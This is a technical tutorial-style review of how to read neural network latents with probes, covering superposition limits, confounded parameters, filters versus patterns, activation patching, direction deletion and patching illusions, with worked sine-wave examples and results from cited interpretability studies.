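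In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how many latents a network needs to make superposed features linearly decodable. Suppose at most k features are active in any input. A linear probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to the overlap between that feature's direction and the probe's. To keep the total error below ε in the worst case, each overlap should be at most about ε/k. Random directions among d latents typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow roughly as k². Garg et al. prove that no choice of directions avoids this nearly quadratic growth.

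A nonlinear method that searches for the few active features behind each latent vector needs only about k log(m/k) latents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features (m) and 100 active at once (k). The nonlinear method needs about 920 latents and the linear one about 20,000, while a typical language model has about 4,096. These figures set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they show only the rough scale. The linear bound also covers the worst combination of features, whereas R² averages over inputs and can be better than the bound suggests. Scaling up the latents' values doesn't help, because the signal and the interference grow by the same factor (*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, 2026).

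Superposition can also hide behind a perfect score if some combinations of features are missing from the data. Suppose two latents encode three features between 0 and 1, of which at most two are active at once:

h₁ = z₁ − z₃ and h₂ = z₂ − z₃

If z₃ is always 0 in our data, h₁ equals z₁, so a linear probe for z₁ has an R² of 1 and the gap is 0. On new inputs where z₁ and z₃ are both active and uniform, the same probe predicts z₁ − z₃, and its R² is −3. If all three pairs were equally common in the training data, the best linear probe would reach an R² of 0.83, while a nonlinear function could recover z₁ exactly, because the latents determine which features are active.

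Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this kind of failure on synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features, holding out some combinations during training. The task was to predict whether one feature exceeded 0.5. Given the true feature directions, a nonlinear search was right about 97 per cent of the time on the held-out combinations, regardless of the number of features. With learned directions and up to 500 features, the search was right 92 per cent of the time and a linear probe 83 per cent.

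Sparse autoencoders, a popular method for finding features with a small trained network, did not solve the problem. In the published abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute this mainly to the autoencoders' fixed encoder, which replaces a separate search for each input. In a revised version, they instead attribute it to the feature directions the autoencoders learn, because running the search with those directions did not close the gap.

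Encoding three parameters in 192 latents doesn't require superposition. But a network trained on many kinds of signal may encode far more than 192 features, and some of them could interfere with the direction for frequency. Interference doesn't necessarily prevent linear decoding. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) shows that when features vary together, the overlap between them can help reconstruct each one. If all the features together vary along no more directions than there are latents, a linear decoder can recover every feature exactly.

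### When training should produce linear latents

Theory predicts a linear representation in some cases. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a method that trains a network to give similar latents to two related inputs, such as neighbouring video frames. LeJEPA also uses LeWorldModel's Gaussian objective, which gives the latents equal variance in every direction and so stops the network from mapping every input to the same latents.

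They prove that the latents must be a linear function of the parameters under these assumptions:

- The parameters z are independent, and each has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The parameters of the second input are z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, where ρ is between 0 and 1 and η is fresh Gaussian noise.
- The network has exactly as many latents as there are parameters.
- Training reaches the best possible value of both objectives.

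The process that turns parameters into inputs can be unknown and highly nonlinear.

The argument starts from the fixed variance of the latents. If each latent must have variance 1, making its values for the two inputs similar is the same as making them highly correlated. Any function of Gaussian parameters splits into uncorrelated linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, called Hermite polynomials. The part of degree n has a correlation of ρⁿ between the two inputs. If the parts hold shares w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on of a latent's variance, its correlation is

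w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

The two sides are equal only if the latent is entirely linear. With ρ = 0.9, a linear latent has a correlation of 0.9, and one that is half linear and half cubic has 0.81. Nonlinearity always makes the latents less similar, so the best network's latents are linear. Because they are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, they can differ from the true parameters only by a rotation or reflection. Linear probes and the reverse regression then both have an R² of 1.

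The function of a parameter that stays most similar between the two inputs is always increasing or always decreasing. It is a straight line if the parameter has a Gaussian distribution and a curve otherwise. Klindt and colleagues show that it can be straight only if the slope of the logarithm of the parameter's density is linear, and only a Gaussian distribution has this property.

The curvature can be too slight for probes to detect. One example is a parameter z that drifts randomly between −1 and 1 and bounces back at the ends, although this case falls slightly outside the theorem's assumptions. Its most stable function is sin(πz/2), and a linear probe on that latent recovers z with an R² of 0.986. The ideal gap is therefore only 0.014, which ordinary fitting errors could easily hide.

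The theory held up well in experiments with Gaussian parameters. With up to 2,048 parameters, linear probes on the latents had an R² above 0.999, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for linear probes on the scrambled inputs. Klindt and colleagues also trained networks on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, R² reached 0.95 in both directions. When the angles came from recordings of the arm performing a task, the best reverse R² was 0.50, and linear probes in that case recovered the two angles with R² values of 0.80 and 0.78. The recordings also broke other assumptions, including equal speeds for the two joints, so the non-Gaussian angles may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

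The result doesn't fully apply to LeWorldModel, whose 192 latents far outnumber the positions and angles in Push-T. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) points out that making the latents Gaussian does not determine which directions carry the parameters when there are so many spare directions. If all 192 need equal variance, the spare ones must contain something else, such as nonlinear functions of the same parameters. Linear probes could still work well, but reverse R² would be close to zero.

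Even where the theorem holds, a rotation can mix all the parameters, so a single latent need not correspond to a single parameter. A linear probe can undo the mixing, but it needs labels. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) proves that the parameters can be separated without labels if each affects a different set of observed variables and a technical condition rules out exact cancellations. Our sine wave doesn't meet the first requirement, because amplitude, frequency and phase each affect all 250 samples.

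## How do correlated parameters mislead a probe?

Our program has so far drawn amplitude, frequency and phase independently. When two parameters vary together, a probe can predict one of them from latents that contain only the other.

Suppose the program draws f as before. For nine waves in ten, it then computes the amplitude from the frequency, as A = 0.5 + (f − 0.5)/3, and for the tenth it draws A independently. Both parameters keep their uniform distributions, but they now have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose also that one latent equals f and the latents contain nothing else. The best prediction of A is then the average amplitude at each frequency:

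Â = 0.9 × [0.5 + (f − 0.5)/3] + 0.1 × 1.25 = 1.25 + 0.3 (f − 2.75)

These predictions have a variance of 0.3² × 1.69 = 0.152, and A has a variance of 0.1875, so

R² = 0.152 / 0.1875 = 0.81

This is the square of the correlation. Yet doubling a wave's amplitude while keeping its frequency the same would not change the latents.

An MLP probe also scores 0.81, because the average amplitude at each frequency already lies on a straight line. The probe gap is therefore 0, so a small gap does not rule out this mistake. The correlation can also create a gap. If the program made middle frequencies loudest and treated low and high ones alike, a linear probe for amplitude would score 0 and an MLP probe could score well. A researcher might then wrongly report a nonlinear encoding of amplitude. Comparing against an untrained network would not reveal the mistake either, because if training makes frequency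 easier to decode, the score for amplitude also rises.

### Breaking the correlation

If we have the generator, the best remedy is to draw the parameters independently and refit the probe. In our example, the refitted probe's R² for amplitude falls to 0. We could also test the old probe on independent draws, where its R² is −0.81, or on waves whose parameters have a correlation of −0.9, where its R² is −2.43.

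Refitting the probe to independent draws is more reliable than testing the old probe on them. Suppose the latents contain f exactly and also contain A with added noise as large as A's variation. On the correlated waves, the best probe relies mostly on f, because f predicts A more accurately than the noisy copy does, and it scores 0.84. On independent draws, the same probe scores −0.30, which wrongly suggests that the latents contain nothing about amplitude. A probe refitted to the independent draws scores 0.50.

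Even when parameters are drawn independently, they still correlate with quantities that depend on several of them. The steepest slope of our wave is 2πfA. If a latent contained only this slope, a linear probe would have an R² of 0.60 for frequency and 0.32 for amplitude. Independent draws can also produce inputs unlike any in the network's training data. If a network was trained only on fast loud waves and slow quiet ones, its latents for a slow loud wave may not show how it encodes waves like those in training.

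### Partial R² and confound removal

When we can't redraw the data, we can ask how much the latents add to a known confound c, which here is the frequency. Partial R² is the share of the variance left over by the confound that the latents account for:

partial R² = [R²(c, h) − R²(c)] / [1 − R²(c)]

R²(c) is the score of a probe given only the confound, and R²(c, h) is the score of a probe given both the confound and the latents. If the latents contain only f, both scores are 0.81 and the partial R² is 0. If they contain the noisy copy of A, R²(c, h) rises to 0.84 and the partial R² is (0.84 − 0.81)/0.19 = 0.16. This is well below the 0.50 we got from independent draws because only 19 per cent of the amplitude's variance is unrelated to frequency, and the noise obscures most of that portion.

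Another common method is to regress every latent on the confound and keep only the residuals. This can delete real signal. If we fit a linear probe for the original target on those residuals, its score is

R²(c, h) − R²(c)

Even if the latents contained both A and f perfectly, the amplitude score would fall from 1 to 0.19. Removing the confound from the target as well gives the partial R², which is 1 here.

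Elabid and colleagues removed confounds from the target only. They trained a network to compress molecules, written as strings of symbols, into 256 latents and rebuild them. Large molecules have long strings, so a probe for size could succeed by detecting length. For each property, they fitted a linear prediction from four statistics of the string (its length, two symbol counts and the variety of its symbols), subtracted it, and trained new probes on the remainder:

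| Property | Linear R², before | Linear R², after | MLP R², before | MLP R², after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of atoms other than hydrogen | 0.975 | 0.655 | 0.996 | 0.933 |
| Molecular weight | 0.948 | 0.592 | 0.990 | 0.938 |
| Tendency to dissolve in fat | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.934 | 0.901 |
| Share of saturated carbon atoms | 0.895 | 0.831 | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Number of bridgehead atoms in rings | 0.152 | 0.121 | 0.785 | 0.771 |

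Elabid and colleagues treat a large drop in R² as a sign that the confounds produced the original score, but R² can also drop because removing the confounds from the target leaves less variance to explain. The four statistics alone predict the tendency to dissolve in fat with an R² of 0.361. If the latents also contain those statistics as weighted sums, the linear probe's new score should equal the partial R², which is (0.797 − 0.361)/(1 − 0.361) = 0.68. The measured value is 0.69, so the probe's errors stayed about the same size while the variance in the denominator shrank by 36 per cent.

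The same division enlarges the probe gap. For the number of atoms, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.28, because the string statistics leave only about 5 to 7 per cent of the variance unexplained. A strong correlation can therefore hide a gap as well as create one. In our example, if the latents encode f linearly and A only nonlinearly, the gap for amplitude can't exceed 0.19, even though the linear probe recovers nothing about amplitude beyond what frequency predicts.

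The exact size of the gap for the number of atoms is uncertain. In a separate comparison, ridge regression scored 0.769 after removal and ordinary least squares scored 0.655. Using the ridge score would reduce the gap to 0.16. With 256 latents and more than 600,000 training molecules, least squares should hardly overfit, so the two fits probably differed in something besides the ridge penalty.

A further problem is that the MLP scores after removal can still reflect the confound, because the removal was linear. Suppose the latents contain only the confound z, uniform between −1 and 1, and the target is z + z². Removing z from the target by linear regression leaves z², up to a constant. The linear probe's score then falls from 0.79 to 0, but an MLP probe still scores 1 because it can compute z² from z. The regression that removes a confound should be at least as flexible as the probe that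 follows it.

### Places, dates and word statistics

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes may have relied on facts that correlate with a city's location rather than on the location itself, and researchers can't move real cities to check. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) instead measured how much of their result simpler word statistics can reproduce.

Barenholtz used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of 300 numbers based on the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. The average of the vectors for the words in a name stood in for the language model's latents. The data were Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, with the original split and ridge regression. GloVe and Word2Vec are two sets of word vectors, and the last row of this table comes from a predictor that knows the true country or century and always guesses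 its average:

| Representation | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Year of death R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| True country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Word vectors account for about half of the variance, slightly less than Garg's best predictors explained using spelling, so an R² of 0.5 for location is no evidence of an internal map. But the language models do much better. Adding GloVe to Llama's latents left the scores unchanged, so Llama's partial R² given GloVe is (0.88 − 0.47)/(1 − 0.47) = 0.77 for latitude, 0.74 for longitude and 0.56 for year of death.

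Part of the language models' advantage may come from working out which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz tested this with vectors that represent whole Wikipedia articles instead of words. On the entries that have such a vector, the article vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death, while Llama reached 0.89 and 0.90 for the coordinates and 0.82 for year of death. The article vectors roughly matched Pythia's R² on coordinates, but their median error was 2,448 kilometres, compared with 1,192 for Pythia and 758 for Llama. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so it did not reflect the twofold difference in typical accuracy between the article vectors and Pythia. The article vectors also had the advantages of being matched to the correct entry in advance and of coming from Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

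Barenholtz also removed from Llama's latents everything that a linear function of the word vectors could predict. The R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. This adds little to the scores in the table, because subtracting the GloVe and Word2Vec scores from 0.88 already gives 0.31 to 0.41. Removing country membership reduced the score to 0.01 or less. This drop is not decisive, because country alone predicts latitude with an R² of 0.96, so even latents that contained the exact coordinates would score only 0.04 after this removal.

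The order of places within each country is more informative. With the ordinary probe, the correlation between Llama's predicted and true latitudes within countries was only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz concludes that most of the language models' advantage comes from identifying the right country. But a new probe, fitted after removing country membership, raised Llama's correlation to 0.55. The ordinary probe had apparently missed some of the geography within countries because differences between countries dominate its training error.

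Holding out whole continents breaks some of the correlations between words and places. Probes failed to predict coordinates on the held-out continents from any of the representations. For latitude and longitude, R² was −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama, and −0.52 and −0.89 with GloVe. For held-out periods of history, R² was 0.19 with Llama and below zero with both sets of word vectors. The failures on continents are evidence against a single linear map of the world, but probes could also fail this way if the latents encode location along a curve.

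Barenholtz does not claim that language models lack internal models of the world. The word vector results show that a probe could reach a moderate score from fixed associations, but they do not explain how Llama reaches a higher one. The largest language model in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better on the held-out continents.

### Filters and patterns

Correlations also affect what we can learn from a probe's weights. The weight vector w can be very different from the direction in which the latents move when the parameter changes, though the two are easy to confuse.

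Suppose one latent is h₁ = f + A and another is h₂ = A, where frequency f and amplitude A are independent. The probe for frequency must compute h₁ − h₂, so its weights are (1, −1). The second latent contains no information about frequency, but it gets as large a weight as the first because the probe uses it to cancel the amplitude in h₁. When f increases and A stays fixed, the latents move along (1, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the weight vector.

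Statisticians call a variable like h₂ a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure also changes with age, a good predictor needs the patient's age as an input to correct for that change.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the weights a filter and the direction of movement a pattern. They warn that a surgeon who relied on filter weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place. In one example, two classes differ only in the first of two channels, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Including the second channel raises the correlation with the class from 0.83 to 0.92 because the two channels have correlated noise.

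For a single probe, we can convert the filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the latents, Σ:

a = Σw / Var(p̂) = Cov(h, p̂) / Var(p̂)

For our two latents, this gives the correct result, (1, 0). The filter and pattern point in the same direction if the latents are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

The filter and the pattern can also be almost perpendicular. If h₁ = f + 10A, the filter becomes (1, −10) and the pattern stays (1, 0), so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.10. Garg and colleagues prove that such pairs are possible in general, but not if both vectors must have a length close to 1. The formula always gives w·a = 1, so the cosine is 1 divided by the product of the two lengths, and it can be small only if at least one vector is long.

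Filters and patterns differ greatly in real networks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the two for 150 linear probes on two language models, and finds median cosines between them of 0.30 and 0.23. The patterns were also more stable when each probe was fitted five times to overlapping sets of questions. The least similar pair of filters among the five had a median cosine of 0.82 on one model and 0.84 on the other, compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

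The patterns also had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference between the two classes' average latents. This agreement is nearly a mathematical necessity. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that the pattern is exactly proportional to this difference for the classic linear discriminant.

Probe directions for two parameters may be similar only because the parameters are correlated. If the latents are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the cosine between two filters equals the correlation between the two probes' predictions. Elabid and colleagues found a cosine of 0.94 between the filters for molecular weight and number of atoms, whose correlation is 0.95, and took such matches as evidence that the latents preserve chemical relationships. However, training pushed these latents towards being uncorrelated with equal variance,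 so the cosine between any two accurate probes would be close to the correlation between their parameters.

Patterns can still mix the effects of correlated parameters. Suppose the latents are h₁ = f (frequency) and h₂ = A (amplitude), both rescaled to variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The filter for frequency is (1, 0), which is also how the latents move when f alone changes. The pattern is (1, 0.9), because amplitude tends to rise with frequency in these data. To separate the effects of f and A, we have to regress the latents on both parameters at once.

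### Predicting the latents from the parameters

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use this reversed regression to compare how much different features contribute to a network's latents. They fit ridge regression from all the features to the latents and record the unexplained variance (1 minus reverse R²). They then refit without one group of features and take the increase in unexplained variance as that group's contribution beyond the other features.

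This gives the right answer in our first example, where the latents contain only f. The unexplained variance stays at 0 when we leave out amplitude and rises to 0.19 when we leave out frequency.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to wav2vec2, a speech network, using about 230,000 short frames from audiobooks. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer and averaged equally over the classes. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so these figures don't show which feature matters more. At every layer, leaving the speaker's identity out of the reversed regression increased the unexplained variance less than leaving out the speech sounds.

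The contrast was sharper in a version of the network that Shen and colleagues had trained further to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still recover the speech sounds from its upper layers with some accuracy, but leaving the speech sounds out of the reversed regression made almost no difference. Omitting the speaker's identity left nearly all the variance unexplained.

They also tested whether probes for grammar succeed only because particular words tend to have particular grammatical roles. They included static word vectors alongside the grammatical features in the reversed regression. Removing the grammatical features still increased the unexplained variance, both in speech networks and in the language model BERT, though removing the word vectors increased it more. Word identity, at least as those vectors capture it, therefore doesn't explain all of grammar's contribution.

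Correlation still limits what this method can measure, because the method assigns variance shared by two features to neither of them. If h₁ = f and h₂ = A with a correlation of 0.9, leaving out either parameter raises the unexplained variance by only 0.095, even though together they explain all of it. If the latents encode a third quantity that the researcher left out, the method attributes its effect to a listed feature that correlates with it. Shen and colleagues also caution that a group's contribution depends on how many numbers describe it, and that their linear regression can miss nonlinear relationships.

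## Does the network use what a probe can read?

A parameter can account for most of the variance in a network's latents without affecting the network's output. Suppose the latents are h = (f, 10A), where f is frequency and A is amplitude, both rescaled to variance 1, and the output layer computes 3h₁. Probes recover both parameters perfectly, and amplitude accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, but the output depends only on frequency. Changing the latents reveals this, because adding 1 to h₁ raises the output by 3 and adding 1 to h₂ doesn't change it.

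In real networks, a probe can also read information from a layer where the network does not use it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies a transformer that had to infer how expert its partner was. Probes read the expertise best at layer 8, but changing the latents there had no effect on the output. The same change began to affect the output only near layer 36.

### Copying latents from one wave to another

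The most common intervention is activation patching. We run the network on wave A and on wave B, copy some of the latents from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. Sharma and colleagues measured how far this moves the prediction towards the one for wave B:

causal effect = 1 − MSE(ŷ_patched, ŷ_B) / MSE(ŷ_A, ŷ_B)

A value of 0 means that the prediction came no closer to B's, and 1 means that it became B's prediction.

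They patched DVA-PFN with 50 pairs of sine waves whose frequencies differed by at least 1 Hz. Replacing the latents at the query points before the first block had no effect, because those latents contain only the query times, which both waves share. Replacing them after the first block, or at any later layer, had a causal effect of 0.999. According to the paper's description of the network, the later blocks can still read the heights of wave A, but they apparently make little use of them. As expected in the two controls, replacing the encoded heights, which amounts to replacing the input, gave 0.999, and replacing the encoded times gave 0.

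Full replacement transfers everything that differs between the waves, so it doesn't isolate frequency. Sharma and colleagues therefore computed the principal components of the latents, ranked them by their correlation with frequency, and patched only some of them. These are the causal effects after the second of DVA-PFN's six blocks:

| Directions patched, out of 128 | Most correlated with frequency | Random | Least correlated |
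|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Patching the single direction most correlated with frequency had almost no causal effect. The network may still use that direction, because the formula compares whole predictions. Suppose a patch gave the prediction B's frequency but left it with A's phase. If the phases are independent, two waves of amplitude 1 have an average squared difference of 1 whether or not their frequencies match. The causal effect would then be about 0, even though the patch had transferred the frequency perfectly.

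In nanoTabPFN, the network trained on decision trees, patching 16 of the 192 directions, again ranked by correlation with frequency, gave a causal effect of 0.68, compared with 0.06 for 16 random directions and 0.01 for the 16 least correlated. The waves had random phases, so the top directions must have carried more than frequency. Sharma and colleagues also patched the last block, which is followed only by the prediction head, so the latents at each point must already contain the predicted height. The directions that correlate with frequency evidently overlap with those the head uses. The DVA-PFN result is better evidence that the network computes with directions correlated with frequency, because four blocks follow the patch.

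Random directions are also a lenient control. On average, 16 random directions hold only 8 per cent of the variance in 192 latents, and the top-ranked directions can hold far more. Some of the contrast may therefore reflect how much each patch changed.

### The harmonic oscillator, tested in full

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, combined probes and interventions to investigate which method a network uses to predict the motion of a mass on a spring. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and 2 to 32 latents per sequence position. Each received the mass's position x and velocity v at equal time steps Δt and had to predict the next pair. Without friction, the mass's position traces a sine wave over time.

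The equation of motion says that the rate of change of (x, v) is a matrix M times (x, v), where

M = [0, 1; −ω₀², −2γ]

Here ω₀ sets the frequency, γ sets the damping, and the semicolon separates the two rows. Kantamneni and colleagues considered three numerical methods, each of which needs a different quantity that is not in the input:

| Method | Next state | Quantity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | A weighted sum of recent states and their rates of change | MΔt |
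| Taylor expansion | The current state plus terms for its higher derivatives | (MΔt)ʲ |
| Matrix exponential | The current state times one matrix | e^(MΔt) |

Only the matrix exponential is exact for steps of any length. For example, an undamped spring with ω₀ = π/2 completes a quarter of a cycle in one second. If it starts at x = 1 and v = 0, the matrix exponential correctly puts it at x = 0 after a one-second step, while the simplest multistep rule, which adds MΔt times the current state, leaves it at x = 1.

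They judged each method by four criteria:

1. Probes can recover its quantity from the latents.
2. Networks that encode the quantity better also predict better.
3. The quantity accounts for most of the variance in some of the latents, as measured by reverse R².
4. Changing the quantity in the latents changes the output predictably.

To test the fourth criterion, they fitted a linear regression from the quantity to the latents and replaced the real latents with the regression's predictions. They then counted the networks that still predicted the motion better than guessing the mean. These are the results without damping, with the best R² values found for the first and third criteria:

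| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, R² | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Reverse R² | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential did best on every criterion, and replacements based on it produced errors about ten times smaller. In two networks, Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the time step Δt inside the quantity before rebuilding the latents. The predictions followed the changed time step most reliably when the quantity was the matrix exponential.

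Probing only for MΔt gives an R² of 0.66, which could be mistaken for evidence that the networks use a multistep method. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated latents that contained only the matrix exponential. On these, the encoding and reverse R² for the other two methods were close to those from the real networks, so much of the evidence for these methods is probably a by-product of the matrix exponential. The cause is the same kind of correlation that let a probe read amplitude from frequency. Without damping, e^(MΔt) contains the cosine and sine of ω₀Δt. At a fixed frequency, a linear fit to these recovers Δt with an R² of 0.61, as it did for a raw phase, but the R² is lower when the frequency also varies.

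With damping, the evidence was much weaker. The best encoding scores fell to 0.51, 0.25 and 0.54, and reverse R² was at most 0.16 for any method. Together, the three quantities explained less than a quarter of the variance in the latents, and the paper gives no intervention score. The networks may have used a method outside the list. The damped data had shorter time steps, which make approximate methods more accurate, and the motion dies away, so precision matters less. Networks trained on damped oscillations could also predict the motion of springs so heavily damped that they never oscillate. This suggests that one method covers both cases but doesn't show which one.

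Even for the undamped spring, the study does not rule out that the networks use a second method alongside the matrix exponential. The networks were also tiny, and the data had no noise. Kantamneni and colleagues count a high reverse R² as weak causal evidence. That seems too generous, because amplitude dominated the latents in our opening example but had no effect on the output.

### The Taylor probe

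Kantamneni and colleagues developed their criteria on a simpler task, continuing a series of points on the line y = wx. To find nonlinear codes for the slope w, they designed a Taylor probe, which looks for coefficients that make

a₁w + a₂w² + … + aₙwⁿ

as close as possible to a weighted sum of the latents. The standard method of canonical correlation analysis finds both sets of weights at once. An MLP probe applies its nonlinearity to the latents, whereas the Taylor probe applies it to the parameter.

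The Taylor probe and an MLP probe can therefore disagree. If the only latent is w² and w can have either sign, the Taylor probe scores 1, but an MLP probe can't recover w because w² doesn't determine its sign. If the latents are A cos φ and A sin φ, an MLP probe recovers A, but the Taylor probe scores 0 because no function of A alone correlates with either latent.

Most of the larger networks encoded w linearly, a few encoded it quadratically, and many of the smaller ones did not encode it measurably. A network can predict y₂ without computing w, because (y₁/x₁)x₂, which uses the slope, equals (x₂/x₁)y₁, which uses only a ratio of inputs. When Kantamneni and colleagues edited the latents to set w to 0.5, the edit worked fully in 4 of the 25 networks, partly in 5 and not at all in 16. In networks with a quadratic code, the outputs showed slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5, as we would expect if the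 edit had set only w².

### Deleting a direction

Another common test deletes what the probe found. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the deletion is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

*Refit the Probe* argues that deleting a probe's direction usually leaves the parameter in the latents, so researchers can't conclude, as they often do, that the network needs the parameter if performance drops sharply and doesn't need it if performance stays the same. Suppose two latents both equal f and the probe uses only the first. Deleting the probe's direction leaves the second latent intact. Performance then collapses if the later layers read the first latent, but doesn't change if they read the second.

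Deleting a probe's direction can also damage information about other parameters. Suppose the latents encode frequency f and amplitude A as h₁ = f + A and h₂ = A. The probe for frequency has weights (1, −1), and deleting that direction turns both latents into A + f/2. A network that uses only amplitude, read from h₂, then gets the wrong value, so its output changes even though it never used frequency. If f and A have equal variance, a new probe can still recover f with an R² of 0.20.

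Fitting a new probe after the deletion tests whether the information is still readable. *Refit the Probe* did this for 60 small networks of five architectures, trained on three sequence tasks. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. On one task, counting how deeply brackets are nested, transformers lost close to a third of their accuracy after a deletion, even though the depth remained as readable as before.

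A better test is to fit a linear probe, delete the direction it finds, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or a limit is reached. All those directions are then removed from the running network, and as a control, the same number of random directions are removed instead. The other two tasks were tracking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s so far and combining permutations. On these, deleting one direction had reduced performance above chance by at most 4.9 per cent. Deleting all the directions found reduced it by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions reduced it by at most 4 per cent.

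The tenth combination includes the clearest case of unused information. In one Mamba network, deleting 23 directions lowered the probe's accuracy to 51 per cent, where chance is 50, but the network performed as well as before. Its performance evidently didn't depend on linear decodability at that layer, although a nonlinear code could have survived the deletion.

An MLP probe may still be able to read a parameter after a linear deletion. This limits the method in general, so we should refit the MLP probe as well after the deletion. Wide networks are a further problem because they can store many copies of a parameter, as Joseph and colleagues found for direction of motion. In *Refit the Probe*, only 4 of 16 pretrained networks reached chance after 256 deletions, so the drops measured there probably understate the effect of complete removal.

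### Patches that create their own effect

Patching can also succeed through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three latents:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and the signal travels through h₃. The first latent varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, though changing it could affect the output.

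A probe along the direction (1, 1, 0) reads x perfectly, because h₁ + h₂ = x. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value along this direction from a run with x = 3. The patch raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 3 by adding 1 to each, giving h = (2, 1, 1). The output is then 2·1 + 1 = 3, exactly as if we had changed the input. But the change came from h₂, which is never active on real inputs, while h₃ stayed at 1. Makelov and colleagues add that in this small network the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates, since a rotation can swap the roles of the directions.

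They found a similar case in GPT-2, on sentences where the model must complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with the name of the other person mentioned. Patching one optimised direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the whole layer increased that preference by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, patching the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5 per cent.

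Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of patching perpendicular directions separately add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching everything. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the three-latent network, patching (1, 1, 0) changes the output by +2, (1, −1, 0) by −2, and h₃ by +2. These sum to +2, the effect of patching everything.

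Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every subspace patch with full replacement at the same place. On film reviews, patching a direction trained to change a small language model's answer moved the answer three times as far as full replacement did. Across many tasks, most of this excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of full replacement instead of maximising the change. The comparison would expose the problem in the GPT-2 case but not in the three-latent network, where patching the misleading direction and full replacement both have an effect of +2.

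In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often such detours occur. In four language models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt. On a pronoun task, when the planted units left their normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of successful patches along trained directions depended mainly on the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. The rate was about 30 per cent in one test on Qwen2.5-7B that kept the patch out of the directions that normally carry the signal. Their check can miss pathways whose units all stay within their normal ranges.

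Directions that were not optimised for their effect on the output are less prone to this problem. Ridge regression gives no weight to a latent that never varies, so it would ignore h₂ in the three-latent network. The principal components that Sharma and colleagues patched have the same advantage. A probe fitted to standardised latents needs more care, because converting its weights back to the original scale enlarges those on latents that hardly vary.

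### Editing with a linear probe

A linear probe with weight vector w gives us a single edit that we can apply to any input. To raise the probe's prediction by δ with the smallest possible change, we add δw/‖w‖² to the latents. An MLP probe's gradient differs from one input to the next, so we have to compute it for each input and usually edit the latents in several steps.

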